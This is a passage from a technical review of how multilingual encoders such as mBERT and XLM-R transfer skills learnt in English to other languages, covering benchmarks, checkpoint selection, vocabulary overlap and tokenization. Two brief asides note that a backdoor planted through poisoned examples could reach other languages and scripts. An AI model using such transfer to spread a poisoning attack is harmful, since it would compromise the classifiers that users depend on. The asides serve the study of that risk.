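Transfer depends on the task. mBERT's average gap is 14.1 points for paraphrases, 16.5 for inference, 25.5 for tagging, and 27.5 for MLQA, a question answering test scored here by exact match. The larger XLM-R reduces the inference gap to 10.2 points but the tagging gap only to 24.3. Word-level tasks still lag in newer results. mmBERT base trails the smaller XLM-R by 0.3 points in tagging and 3.2 in name recognition. Marone and colleagues attribute this to how mmBERT's vocabulary handles the space before a word.

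Two benchmarks from 2023 cover many more languages. SIB-200 (Adelani and colleagues) tests topic classification in 205 languages and dialects, and Belebele (Bandarkar and colleagues) tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants. Both use the same collection of English texts and their translations. In 2025, Marone and colleagues replaced XTREME's retrieval tasks with newer ones from MTEB, a collection of tests for text vectors. They also trained models to answer questions in English, then tested them on question answering in Faroese and Tigrinya, two languages absent from mBERT's pre-training.

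### Choosing a checkpoint on English data

In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared four papers that had tested mBERT on MLDoc, a document classification task. All four had started from the same pre-trained model and used the same dataset. Their reported accuracies ranged from 93.2% to 94.2% for English, but from 56.5% to 73.2% for Japanese.

Keung and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT ten times each on MLDoc and XNLI, changing the random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the order of the examples. They saved a checkpoint after every 2% of the training data and kept the one with the best English development score. On both tasks, the ten English scores were within 0.9 points of each other. On MLDoc, however, the French scores ranged from 63.4% to 78.4%. Scores varied less on XNLI, but still by 4.3 points for Thai and 3.3 points for Hindi, from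 58.4% to 61.7%.

Checkpoint choice accounts for a good part of this. Keung and colleagues drew random pairs of checkpoints whose target-language scores differed by at least half a point, and counted how often the English development score changed in the same direction. On XNLI, it did so in 88% of pairs for French, but only 44% for Swahili, 42% for Vietnamese and 35% for Turkish. The checkpoint with the better English score was therefore usually the worse one in Turkish. Scores on a Turkish development set changed in the right direction 85% of the time.

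The proposed explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. Further training on labeled English examples improves the English score a little but may make mBERT forget some of what it learned about other languages.

An experiment in Wu's thesis helps explain why English scores don't reveal the problem. He took two fine-tuned versions of the same encoder, one trained on source-language labels alone and the other on labels in both languages, and mixed their parameters in different proportions. The source-language score stayed high for every mixture, while the target-language score started low and rose steadily as the bilingual version's share increased. Many sets of parameters therefore perform about equally well in the source language but very differently in the target language, and training on source-language labels alone does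 not favor the ones that transfer better.

Keung and colleagues recommend reporting an oracle score next to the zero-shot one. The model still trains only on English, but researchers choose the checkpoint using development data in the target language. On XNLI, the best oracle score for Thai is 57.3%, compared with 55.3% for the best of the ten ordinary runs. The oracle score is an upper bound, since choosing the checkpoint this way requires labels that a zero-shot user wouldn't have. Someone who copies an English-only classifier and has no labelled Hindi text also lacks those labels, and might end up with a checkpoint several points below the published figure.

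All this limits what a single run can show. The two-point difference between mBERT's and EuroBERT's Hindi gaps could easily be due to the seed or the selection method. The nine-point difference between EuroBERT and mmBERT base is much harder to explain this way, although Keung and colleagues measured the variation for mBERT, not for these two models.

### Translated test sets

XNLI's languages are comparable because they share translated test sentences, but each score therefore depends partly on the translator. Hu and colleagues translated the English test set again with Google's internal system. In Hindi, mBERT scored 58.9% on the professional translation and 65.1% on the machine translation. In Urdu, it scored 57.2% and 64.5%. The gap between English and Hindi shrinks from 21.9 points to 15.7 without any change to the model. The machine translations may be easier because they are plainer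 or follow the English wording more closely, though this comparison can't confirm it.

The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. On XQuAD, a question answering test that was also professionally translated, mBERT's F1 in Hindi was 59.2 on the professional version and 54.1 on a machine-translated one. Translated tests can also keep some of the English. Turc and colleagues found that 9.4% of the Greek answers in XQuAD, such as "Lady Gaga", are entirely in Latin characters.

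Some tests avoid translation by collecting text separately in each language. In TyDiQA, people wrote the questions without seeing the answers, so the questions share fewer words with the passages and are harder to answer by matching words. But the passages differ between languages. The larger XLM-R does worse in English than in Finnish or Indonesian on this test, even though its labelled training examples are in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Finnish and Indonesian passages may be easier. A transfer gap calculated from such data therefore reflects differences in test difficulty between languages as well as the loss from transfer.

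### English as the default source

A large gap between English and another language may be due to the source, English, as much as to the target. Turc and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and mT5, a multilingual model that generates text, on each of XNLI's 15 languages in turn, then compared each source's average Z with that of English.

| Source language | mBERT | mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 |
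| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| Bulgarian | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| Thai | −9.4 | +0.5 |
| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 |

German and Russian beat English in both models, even though the German and Russian training sets were machine-translated from the English one. To check whether machine translation was helping, Turc and colleagues retrained the models on XNLI's test set, which exists in human translation, and on a machine translation of the same pairs. German beat English by 1.2 points with human translation and by 0.6 with machine translation.

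On the question-answering benchmark XQuAD, mBERT scored an average of 2.8 F1 points higher in other languages when trained on Russian rather than English. mT5 scored 4.2 points lower when trained on Russian than on English, and 3.0 points lower when trained on German. The best source language therefore depends on the model and the task. The advantages on XNLI are small enough that a different random seed could change the exact order of the source languages.

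The choice of source language can matter more for individual target languages. On XNLI, training mBERT on German instead of English raised Z for Hindi by 4.4 points, and training on Turkish raised it by 4.6. Training on Urdu, which is much more closely related to Hindi, raised it by only 1.5. An attacker who steals an English-only classifier cannot choose the source language, but one who plants a backdoor may be able to choose the language of the poisoned examples. Tests that use only English as the source could then underestimate how far the attack reaches.

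## How can a skill learnt in English work in another language at all?

Most of the evidence supports the following explanation of how a classifier trained in English can label Hindi sentences. mBERT processes both languages with the same layers. Because English and Hindi share a lot of structure, those layers learn to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The task layer, trained on English vectors, then receives similar vectors for Hindi and mostly labels them the same way.

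It is less obvious why filling gaps in separate texts should produce similar vectors. To complete "She drank a glass of ...", the network has to infer that the missing word is something drinkable, and the Hindi version of the sentence requires the same inference. The network could use separate parameters for each language, but it has a limited number of them, so it may do better by sharing them. *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (Dufter and Schütze, 2020) and *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) both propose this explanation, but neither proves it.

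Wu and colleagues show that languages are similar enough for transfer between them to be plausible. They trained separate BERTs for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, then used known translations to find a rotation that would align one model's vectors with another's. A rotation keeps the distances within a language the same, so it can only work if the two sets of vectors already have a similar arrangement. It worked well enough to find translations and to transfer parsing and name recognition from English, although usually less well than training on both languages together.

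### A constant distance between languages

Pires and colleagues looked for the same kind of similarity inside mBERT, before any fine-tuning. They took 5,000 English sentences with their German translations and averaged the word vectors in each sentence, separately for each layer. Then they calculated the average difference between the two languages:

d = (1/M) Σ (vᵢ(German) − vᵢ(English))

M is the number of pairs. They added d to each English sentence's vector and looked for the nearest German vector. In all but the bottom layers, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation more than half the time. The results were similar for English and Russian, and for Urdu and Hindi.

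mBERT therefore keeps languages apart, but at a roughly constant distance. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, went on to manipulate mBERT's internal vectors so that it filled gaps with words from a different language. This gave them word translations without a dictionary.

A constant distance d between English and Hindi vectors does limited harm to a classifier. If the task layer multiplies an English vector v by weights W, the matching Hindi sentence gets the scores W(v + d) = Wv + Wd. The extra term Wd is the same for every Hindi sentence, so it may favour one label, but it doesn't change the differences between sentences. This is a simplification, because the distance is only roughly constant and fine-tuning changes all the layers.

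The shared representation also works across scripts. After training on English, mBERT tags 87.1% of words correctly in Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned the English-only BERT to recognise names and tested it on other languages. Its F1 fell as names in the training and test languages shared fewer word pieces, and was near zero across scripts. mBERT's F1 depended little on this overlap, and stayed between 40 and 70 for language pairs whose names shared almost no pieces.

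But mBERT does need pre-training text in the same language and script as the text it is tested on. Pires and colleagues trained it to tag Hindi and English, then tested it on sentences that mix the two languages. It labelled 86.6% of words correctly when the Hindi words were in Devanagari, and 50.4% when they were in Latin letters, as people often type them.

### English in characters of its own

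Even languages with different scripts share numbers, web addresses and some names. Pires and colleagues suggested that these shared items might lead the model to represent the languages similarly. A number has the same vocabulary entry in every language, so the representations of words that occur near it in English and in Hindi would become more similar, and the effect would spread to other words.

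K, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by removing every shared piece. They shifted the code of each character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. The result, Fake-English, has the grammar and word frequencies of English but no character in common with any other Wikipedia. They then pre-trained BERTs on two languages at a time, taught them inference in English or Fake-English, and tested them in the other language. The table shows accuracy in percent.

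| Target language | Real English | Fake-English | Fake-English, word order shuffled | Fake-English, random target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 |

Without shared word pieces, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. In name recognition, F1 fell by 2.9 points for Russian but rose slightly for Spanish and Hindi. A different script alone is therefore no reason to expect a skill, or an attack that relies on the same kind of transfer, to fail in the target language.

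Transfer must come from something else that the languages share, and the last two columns help narrow down what it is. For the shuffled version, K and colleagues randomly swapped word pieces within each sentence of both pre-training languages. Accuracy fell by 8 to 17 points but stayed well above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Name recognition fell far more, with F1 for Hindi dropping from 62.9 to 2.9. For the last column, they replaced the target-language text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies, and almost nothing transferred. Word frequencies alone are therefore not enough, but information about which words occur together helps even without their order.

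The shuffling test probably overstates the importance of word order for transfer. A model trained only on scrambled sentences may be worse in every language, and K and colleagues don't report how well these models did in Fake-English. They call everything that languages share apart from script "structural similarity", and admit the term is vague.

The evidence from natural languages is also mixed. Pires and colleagues grouped languages by whether the verb usually comes before the object, as in English, or after it, as in Hindi and Japanese, and averaged tagging accuracy over all pairs of different languages.

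| Training languages | Tested on verb-before-object languages | Tested on object-before-verb languages |
|---|---|---|
| Verb before object | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| Object before verb | 64.0 | 64.2 |

Training on languages with the same word order helps a lot in the first group, but in the second, training on languages with English-like word order gives slightly better results. The second group includes languages as different as Basque, Tamil and Japanese, so a shared verb position may matter little. English-trained mBERT tags only 49.4% of Japanese words correctly, but the two languages differ in many ways besides word order.

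K and colleagues also found a sign that the match between languages is far from complete. Their Fake-English model scored 59.6% when both sentences of an inference pair were in Hindi, but only 45.7% when the first was in Fake-English and the second in Hindi. They suggest that the model partly relies on matching words between the two sentences, which is harder across languages.

### How much of the network do the languages have to share?

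mBERT's languages share every layer, but transfer doesn't require this. Wu and colleagues pre-trained eight-layer models on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese, and gave each language its own copy of some layers. With separate copies of the first three layers, inference accuracy in the other language fell by an average of 3.4 points. With separate copies of the first six, it fell by 22.6. When the word vectors were separate as well, Russian and Chinese scored 35.8% and 34.4%, which is close to guessing, and French 51.6%.

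Part of this collapse may be a side effect of the method. Wu and colleagues froze the language-specific layers during fine-tuning, so models with six such layers had only two left to learn the task. Their main results don't include the English scores that would show how much this mattered.

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, never trained the main layers on the second language. They pre-trained a BERT on English alone and froze its layers. To add Hindi, they created a new vector for each piece of a separate Hindi vocabulary and trained only these vectors, on Hindi text. They then put the English vectors back, fine-tuned the layers on an English inference task, and swapped in the Hindi vectors to test the model in Hindi.

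Averaged over XNLI's 15 languages, the basic version scored 67.8%, compared with 71.1% for similar models pre-trained on both languages together. Two changes raised its score to 70.0%. One was to learn separate position vectors for each language, which encode where a word is in the sentence. The other was to add random noise to the input during fine-tuning, so that the layers would handle unfamiliar vectors better.

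Much of what a network learns from English text must therefore apply to other languages, since these layers had processed only English when the new vectors were fitted to them. Question answering was harder, with the basic version averaging an F1 of 61.1, against 67.0 for joint pre-training. It reached 66.8 only after Artetxe and colleagues added small extra layers trained on the second language. One version scored 19.3 in Hindi question answering, though the same pre-trained model was competitive at Hindi inference. A model can evidently do well at inference with a fairly loose match between languages.

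Transfer also depends on the model's depth. K and colleagues compared models with about the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The one-layer model scored 66.6% in Fake-English and 45.0% in Russian. The 12-layer model scored 79.0% and 65.7%, so the gap shrank from 21.6 points to 13.3. A single layer may not be enough to get from the words of one language to anything more general.

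### Lower layers align languages, upper layers do the task

Most of the alignment between languages in mBERT seems to happen in its early layers. To locate it, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, replaced the pre-trained parameters of two neighbouring layers with random numbers, fine-tuned the whole model as usual, and compared its scores with those of an intact mBERT. The table shows how much this changed parsing scores when the model was fine-tuned on English. The intact model scored 88.98 in English and an average of 53.23 in the other languages.

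| Layers reset | Change in English | Average change in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 |

Fine-tuning on English can retrain layers that were reset to random values, so English parsing scores barely drop. But it doesn't teach those layers to give Hindi words vectors that match their English equivalents, and parsing scores in other languages fall by up to 15.8 points. The top layers contribute little to transfer, and resetting them slightly improves results in other languages. Tagging and name recognition show a weaker version of the same pattern. Resetting the first two layers lowers tagging scores by 0.3 points in English and 8.9 in other languages, and name recognition scores by 2.7 points in English and 8.3 in other languages. Results are similar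 when the source language is Russian or Arabic.

The lower layers matter more when the language changes than when the text is an unfamiliar kind of English. Muller and colleagues tested English-trained parsers in both situations. Resetting the bottom two layers lowered scores by 0.9 points on English literary text, but by 5.8 points on French translations of the ordinary English test sentences. The translations kept the same subject matter, so the 5.8-point loss must come from the change of language.

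They also directly measured how similar mBERT's vectors are for translated sentences, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of sentences is arranged in one language with how their translations are arranged in another. For English and Russian, similarity rose to about 78% at layer 5 and then declined. Across languages, greater similarity tended to go with a smaller transfer gap. The rank correlation was 0.76 for parsing and 0.75 for tagging but only 0.47 for name recognition, where similarity leaves much of the variation unexplained.

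This is consistent with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose models transferred fairly well without sharing their first three layers. Separate lower layers can still learn, during pre-training, to deliver matching vectors to the shared layers above them. Layers that start from random numbers and train only on English labels miss that pre-training. Transfer depends on pre-training having adapted the lower layers to both languages, whether or not the languages share them.

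The evidence for this division of labour comes from three word-level tasks. Muller and colleagues mention an earlier study of inference that found no alignment across layers, but they do not resolve the disagreement.

### Do shared words help?

K's experiment shows that transfer can work without shared word pieces, but it doesn't show that shared pieces are useless. Wu and colleagues found much the same with natural languages. Their models with no vocabulary overlap scored 1.2 points lower in inference and 0.8 lower in parsing than models with the usual overlap, but slightly higher in name recognition. When they created extra overlap by replacing some words in the training text with dictionary translations, Chinese inference accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.1%. But dictionary translations also give the model information about which words mean the same, so this gain isn't due to shared spelling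 alone.

Artetxe and colleagues even found separate vocabularies slightly better than a shared one, at 71.1% against 70.4% on XNLI. But the separate vocabularies had 32,000 pieces for each language, while the shared one had 32,000 for two languages. The extra pieces may have outweighed any loss from having none in common.

The strongest opposing evidence comes from *When is BERT Multilingual?* (Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan, 2021). The study paired a natural language with an altered copy and measured how much the score on the copy fell when the model was trained on the original instead. In English inference, the drop was 2 points when only the script was changed, 3 when only the word order was reversed, and 19 when both were. In tagging, the model did 42 points worse with a new script and reversed order than with reversed order alone. Shared words therefore seem to matter most when the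 languages have little else in common.

No natural language simply reverses English word order, though. When Deshpande and colleagues rearranged English to follow French word order, a milder and more realistic change, the lack of shared pieces lowered scores by only 3 points in inference, 6 in name recognition and 1 in tagging. They didn't run the same test with English in Hindi or Japanese word order, where the drop might be larger. They also compared no overlap with complete overlap, which no two natural languages have.

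In the experiments without shared words, Fake-English and Spanish still shared position vectors and the special markers for blanks and sentence boundaries, which may also have helped. Dufter and Schütze tested the effect of sharing these by training very small BERTs on the New Testament and a disguised copy of it. They scored how well the models matched sentences and words across the two versions, from 0 to 1. Giving each version its own position vectors lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.30, while giving each its own special markers lowered it only to 0.66. With both changes, and without the random words from the other language that BERT's training normally mixes in, the score fell to 0.12.

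Dufter and Schütze's corpus had only 228,000 words, and the position vectors look less important in larger experiments. Wu and colleagues lost 4.5 points on natural language inference when they separated all the input vectors, including those for position, and Artetxe and colleagues did better on XNLI with separate position vectors. Dufter and Schütze's study does suggest that using the same text for both languages inflates results with artificial languages. Their score fell from 0.70 to 0.25 when they trained the two versions on different halves of the text. The copies that Deshpande and colleagues used also contained the same sentences in most of their tests, whereas K's Fake-English and Spanish texts were not translations of each other.

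*False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), the most direct recent test, compares four degrees and kinds of vocabulary overlap in six language pairs. Models with any overlap consistently did better at inference and question answering than models with none, even when the shared word pieces meant different things in the two languages. Pieces with the same meaning helped most. These models generate text, so the result may not carry over exactly to encoders like mBERT. Together, the experiments suggest that shared words aren't necessary for transfer but usually improve it, modestly between similar languages and perhaps much more between very different ones.

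### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer research on how models handle several languages is about large models that generate text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses transcoders, which are additional networks that imitate a model's layers with parts that are easier to interpret. It stresses that transcoders need balanced training text so that they don't favour the dominant languages. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), research of this kind finds that the early layers are specific to the input language, the middle layers share much of their processing between languages, and the last layers are specific to the output language.

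This fits mBERT fairly well, since the similarity between its representations of different languages also rises and then declines across the layers. Pires and colleagues had suggested that the last layers need information about the language to predict missing words. A fine-tuned classifier doesn't have to produce words in any language, which may be why it doesn't need the pre-trained version of those layers.

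Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether languages share particular grammatical mechanisms. They isolated the parts of a model's processing that handle a construction, such as subject-verb agreement, in one language and tried to transfer them to another. The transfer worked in all four models and for all three constructions they studied, and it worked better between more similar languages. This is stronger evidence of shared mechanisms than similar vectors alone, because they intervened in the processing itself.

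The link between alignment and transfer has become less certain. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which studies encoders, calls this link insufficiently explained and notes that fine-tuning can reduce alignment, particularly in word-level tasks. But Muller and colleagues had found that alignment survived fine-tuning in such tasks.

Measuring alignment is also difficult. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compares several methods, including the CKA measure used on mBERT, and finds that they disagree. Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, which can make unrelated sentences look alike. The study treats transfer as a useful check on these methods but not as proof of shared representations, because transfer also depends on the form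 of the task, vocabulary overlap, and the amount of target-language text in pre-training.

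## Why does transfer reach some languages better than others?

A parser built on mBERT attaches 94.8% of Italian words correctly after training on Italian, and 94.2% of Japanese words after training on Japanese. After training on English, it attaches 84.6% correctly in Italian and 36.6% in Japanese. Since the parser does about equally well when trained on each language directly, nearly all of the gap after English training comes from transfer.

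Wu and Dredze (2019) reported these scores in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, a year before their study of within-language performance. They tested mBERT in 39 languages, including English, on five tasks: inference, sorting news articles by topic, name recognition, tagging and parsing. No task covers all 39 languages; parsing covers the most, with 31.

Researchers have proposed five causes for these differences in transfer: similarity to the source language, the amount and quality of pre-training text, script and shared word pieces, how finely the tokenizer splits a language's words, and competition between languages for the model's limited capacity. Many languages that are at a disadvantage on one of these factors are at a disadvantage on several, which makes the causes hard to separate.

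### Similarity to English

An English-trained parser learns that an object usually follows its verb, which causes errors in Japanese, where the object comes before the verb. Wu and Dredze list the languages by how much their word order differs from that of English, which scores 0. The table shows the percentage of words the parser attached correctly in nine of these languages.

| Language | Word-order distance | Trained on the same language | Trained on English |
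|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 0.06 | 93.6 | 80.6 |
| Italian | 0.12 | 94.8 | 84.6 |
| Bulgarian | 0.14 | 95.2 | 83.3 |
| Hebrew | 0.14 | 91.9 | 67.5 |
| Slovak | 0.17 | 93.8 | 82.7 |
| Indonesian | 0.17 | 86.3 | 62.6 |
| Latin | 0.28 | 85.2 | 47.9 |
| Hindi | 0.40 | 94.8 | 49.8 |
| Japanese | 0.49 | 94.2 | 36.6 |

Across all 30 target languages, the correlation between word-order distance from English and the English-trained model's score is about −0.89, calculated from the reported results. The distant languages account for most of this correlation. Among the 21 languages with a distance of 0.17 or less, it is only about −0.4, and scores range from 62.6 to 84.6. Hebrew and Bulgarian are equally far from English in word order, but their scores differ by almost 16 points. Bulgarian is distantly related to English, while Hebrew is unrelated, so some other kind of similarity may matter.

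Similarity also fails to explain some results for other source languages. Hindi and Urdu are very close, yet Turc and colleagues found that German was a better source than Urdu for inference in Hindi. However, Boguraev and colleagues found in 2026 that grammatical mechanisms carried over better between more similar languages, which is direct evidence that similarity matters inside the model.

### The amount and quality of text

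mBERT can only match a Swahili word with its English counterpart if it has learnt a good vector for the Swahili word, and for that it needs to meet the word in many contexts. Repeating a small Wikipedia helps less and less. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, express this in a formula for how much new text a repeated text is worth:

S(D) = D, if D ≤ U

S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D > U

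U is the amount of distinct text available in a language, D is the amount the model processes in training, counting repeats, and λ controls how quickly repeats lose their value. During the first pass, every word piece counts in full. Each later pass adds less, and the total never exceeds U(1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.5, for example, repetition could never make the Yoruba Wikipedia count for more than three times its size.

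Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula, as part of a larger one, to 774 training runs of language models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For Hindi and Swahili, which have much less text than English in their collection, they found that extra computation improved the models less and less once the text had been repeated many times. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, rather than task accuracy, so a low loss in Swahili doesn't show that a skill taught in English will work there.

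The best-known comparison of transfer on tasks is *From Zero to Hero*, by Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020). They trained mBERT and the smaller version of XLM-R on English, tested them on up to 14 other languages per task, and checked which factors correlated with good transfer. They measured similarity by comparing English and the target language on a list of features from a linguistic database, such as whether the subject comes before the verb. The table shows the correlations for mBERT.

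| Task | Similar grammar | Similar sounds | Amount of pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Tagging | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Name recognition | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Inference | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Question answering | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Lauscher and colleagues used regression to find the combination of features that best predicted the transfer scores. For mBERT's parsing and tagging, the best predictor was grammatical similarity alone. For question answering, it was the amount of training text alone. For inference, it was a combination of grammatical similarity, amount of training text and membership of the same language family, with roughly equal weights. They suggest that a model can learn the structure of a language from fairly little text but needs much more to learn what its words mean.

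Urdu is related to English and Chinese is not, but Chinese has a far larger Wikipedia. In natural language inference, mBERT scores 13.6 points lower on Chinese than on English, and 23.4 points lower on Urdu. In parsing, where grammar matters more, the drop from English is 43.9 points for Chinese, compared with 14.3 for Swedish.

Lauscher and colleagues gave the English-trained models further training on 1,000 labelled examples in the target language. In parsing, this raised mBERT's average by 29.8 points, more than three quarters of what it had lost in transfer from English. In inference, it raised the average by only 2.2 points, about 13% of the loss. As with tagging in XTREME, mBERT's knowledge of the languages was probably not the main problem in parsing. The comparison favours parsing somewhat, since a parsed sentence provides a label for every word and an inference pair provides only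 one.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount, as the template-written Cebuano Wikipedia suggested. *Multilingual BERT Language Model for Medical Tasks* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that continuing mBERT's pre-training on Dutch clinical text worked better than continuing it on general Dutch biomedical text. The main Dutch task was to pick out patients from clinical notes, so the clinical text was also more similar to the test data. When text seems to be of higher quality, the reason may often be that it is closer to the task.

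### Script and shared word pieces

Transfer can happen directly through word pieces that occur in both languages. For example, English and Chinese texts share a single entry for "DNA" in mBERT's vocabulary, so when fine-tuning on English adjusts the vector for that entry, the change also applies in Chinese.

Wu and Dredze measured how much of a target-language test set could benefit:

p = 100 × (occurrences of pieces that also appear in the English training set) / (occurrences of all pieces)

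For languages in the same broad family as English, usually between 50% and 75% of word pieces were shared with English, counting repeats. When each distinct piece was counted only once, the share was usually below 50%, so the shared pieces tend to be frequent ones. Higher overlap went with better transfer in four of the five tasks, all except natural language inference, with correlations above 0.5.

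These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the name recognition data covers only five languages, including English, and the news data only eight. Overlap also partly reflects other similarities between languages. Dutch, for example, shares many word pieces with English because the two are related. When K and colleagues removed all shared pieces by giving English an invented script, inference accuracy barely changed.

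Longpre and colleagues nevertheless consider shared script a main cause of transfer. They tested whether one language helps a model learn another by training it on equal amounts of both:

score = 2 − (text the bilingual model needs) / (text the monolingual model needs)

The monolingual model processes 42 billion word pieces of the target language, and the score depends on how much text the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss. Half of the bilingual model's text is in the other language. If it needs 84 billion word pieces in total, it has processed as much target-language text as the monolingual model, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the other language has helped, and the score is 0.5. If it needs more than 84 billion, the other language has hindered learning, and the score is negative.

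The scores cover every combination of 38 languages, a matrix of 1,444 cells. Training models for all of them would have taken a great deal of compute, so 80 pairs were measured directly and the rest were estimated from other training results. The estimates account for 85% of the variation in the measured scores. Pairs with the same script average −0.23, and pairs with different scripts average −0.39. Both averages are negative, so the typical partner language slows learning compared with spending the same effort on the target language alone. Belonging to the same language family also improves the score, but by less than sharing a script.

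English is among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the matrix, more than any other language. Urdu and Pashto have clearly negative scores with every partner. How much one language helps another is a poor predictor of how much the second helps the first. The correlation across all pairs is −0.11, although pairs such as French and Spanish help each other about equally.

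Longpre and colleagues take the larger effect of script as evidence that shared word pieces matter more than shared grammar. But languages with the same script also often come from the same region, borrow words from each other and have similar kinds of text online. K and colleagues changed only the script, so their experiment is a better test of its effect. Both results can still be right. Shared word pieces may help a model learn a language from less text but make little difference once it has enough, and they may affect loss more than performance on natural language inference.

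Script matters far more when a model has had no pre-training in the target language. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2020), in *Sources of Transfer in Multilingual Named Entity Recognition*, trained a name tagger from scratch on ten languages. It processed text as bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters, rather than as word pieces. On languages outside its training data, it got an F1 of 29.0 in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet like most of the ten, but 1.6 in Russian and 2.1 in Bengali, whose scripts were new to it. mBERT's pre-training included Cyrillic and Bengali text, so neither script is new to mBERT.

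### How finely the vocabulary cuts a language

The English sentence "The children will not see you" is "Watoto hawatakuona" in Swahili. The Swahili verb expresses most of the sentence in one word: *ha* (not), *wa* (they), *ta* (will), *ku* (you), *ona* (see).

mBERT's software cuts a word from the left. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on. The six English words are common enough to have entries of their own. Swahili made up a tiny part of the text from which Google built the vocabulary, so few entries suit it, and the software has to use fragments that are frequent in other languages. The cuts below are invented to show the principle.

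| Text | Pieces | Pieces per word |
|---|---|---|
| English | The · children · will · not · see · you | 1 |
| Swahili, with a vocabulary built for Swahili | Watoto · hawata · ku · ona | 2 |
| Swahili, with a vocabulary built for 104 languages | Wat · oto · haw · ata · ku · on · a | 3.5 |

The number of pieces per word is called fertility. Part of the difference between 1 and 3.5 is due to Swahili grammar, so even a good Swahili vocabulary would split the verb. The avoidable part is the difference between 2 and 3.5. In the last row, "ona", which means "see", is no longer a single piece. The model has to compute its meaning from the vectors for "on" and "a", which it also uses for unrelated words in many other languages. The extra pieces also take up more of the model's limited input length.

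In the most extreme cases, mBERT's vocabulary lacks a language's script altogether. Mueller and colleagues left Amharic out of their mBERT experiments for this reason.

Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, examined how a model's performance is affected when its tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces, makes those pieces very small. They fine-tuned mBERT and existing monolingual BERTs in nine languages on five tasks, training and testing in the same language. The monolingual models did better on average in every task, though often only slightly. Some of them had been trained on far more text in their language than mBERT had, and the Turkish model on more than 40 times as much. mBERT's tokenizer also split text in some languages into much smaller pieces than the monolingual models' tokenizers did.

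The nine languages can be sorted by these two differences. The table shows how many points higher the monolingual model scores than mBERT in parsing when the parser must also name the relation correctly.

| | mBERT cuts about as finely | mBERT cuts much more finely |
|---|---|---|
| Similar amount of text | English 0.6, Chinese 0.6, Japanese 0.7 | Russian 1.4 |
| More text for the monolingual model | Indonesian −1.2 | Korean 1.5, Arabic 1.8, Finnish 5.7, Turkish 5.8 |

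mBERT falls furthest behind single-language models where it had less training text and also splits words less well. In Indonesian, where it had less text but splits words about as well, it outperforms the Indonesian model. However, two of the four combinations of text amount and splitting quality are represented by only one language each, and the Indonesian model may not be very good.

Rust and colleagues trained new models on identical text, changing only the vocabulary. They concluded that a vocabulary made for the language is as important as the amount of pre-training text. Giving mBERT itself such a vocabulary improved its results in almost every task and language. Longpre and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in newer models. A model trained on a single language needed more computation to reach the same loss when it used a multilingual vocabulary.

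Neither study measured transfer from English. A vocabulary that makes Finnish harder to learn probably also makes it harder to match with English, but splitting Finnish words into better tokens could in principle help a model trained on Finnish labels more than one trained on English labels.

### The curse of multilinguality

The 104 languages also share mBERT's twelve layers. While developing XLM-R, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues noticed the effect of fitting many languages into one model and called it the "curse of multilinguality". As Lauscher and colleagues describe it, adding languages to a model of fixed size improves transfer at first, because what the model learns from one language helps it with others. Past a certain number, each further language makes transfer worse. A larger model can take in more languages before this happens.

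Wu and Dredze compare mBERT with a version of XLM pre-trained on only the 15 languages of XNLI. After training on inference in English, XLM is 1.1 points better than mBERT in English (83.2% against 82.1%) but 14.2 points better in Swahili (64.6% against 50.4%). Wu and Dredze suspect that pre-training on fewer languages helped. XLM also has about 40% more parameters and receives a marker for the language of its input, so the number of languages may account for only part of the gain.

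Longpre and colleagues turned the curse into a formula. For a model with N parameters that learns K languages from D word pieces of text in each, they estimate the loss as

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

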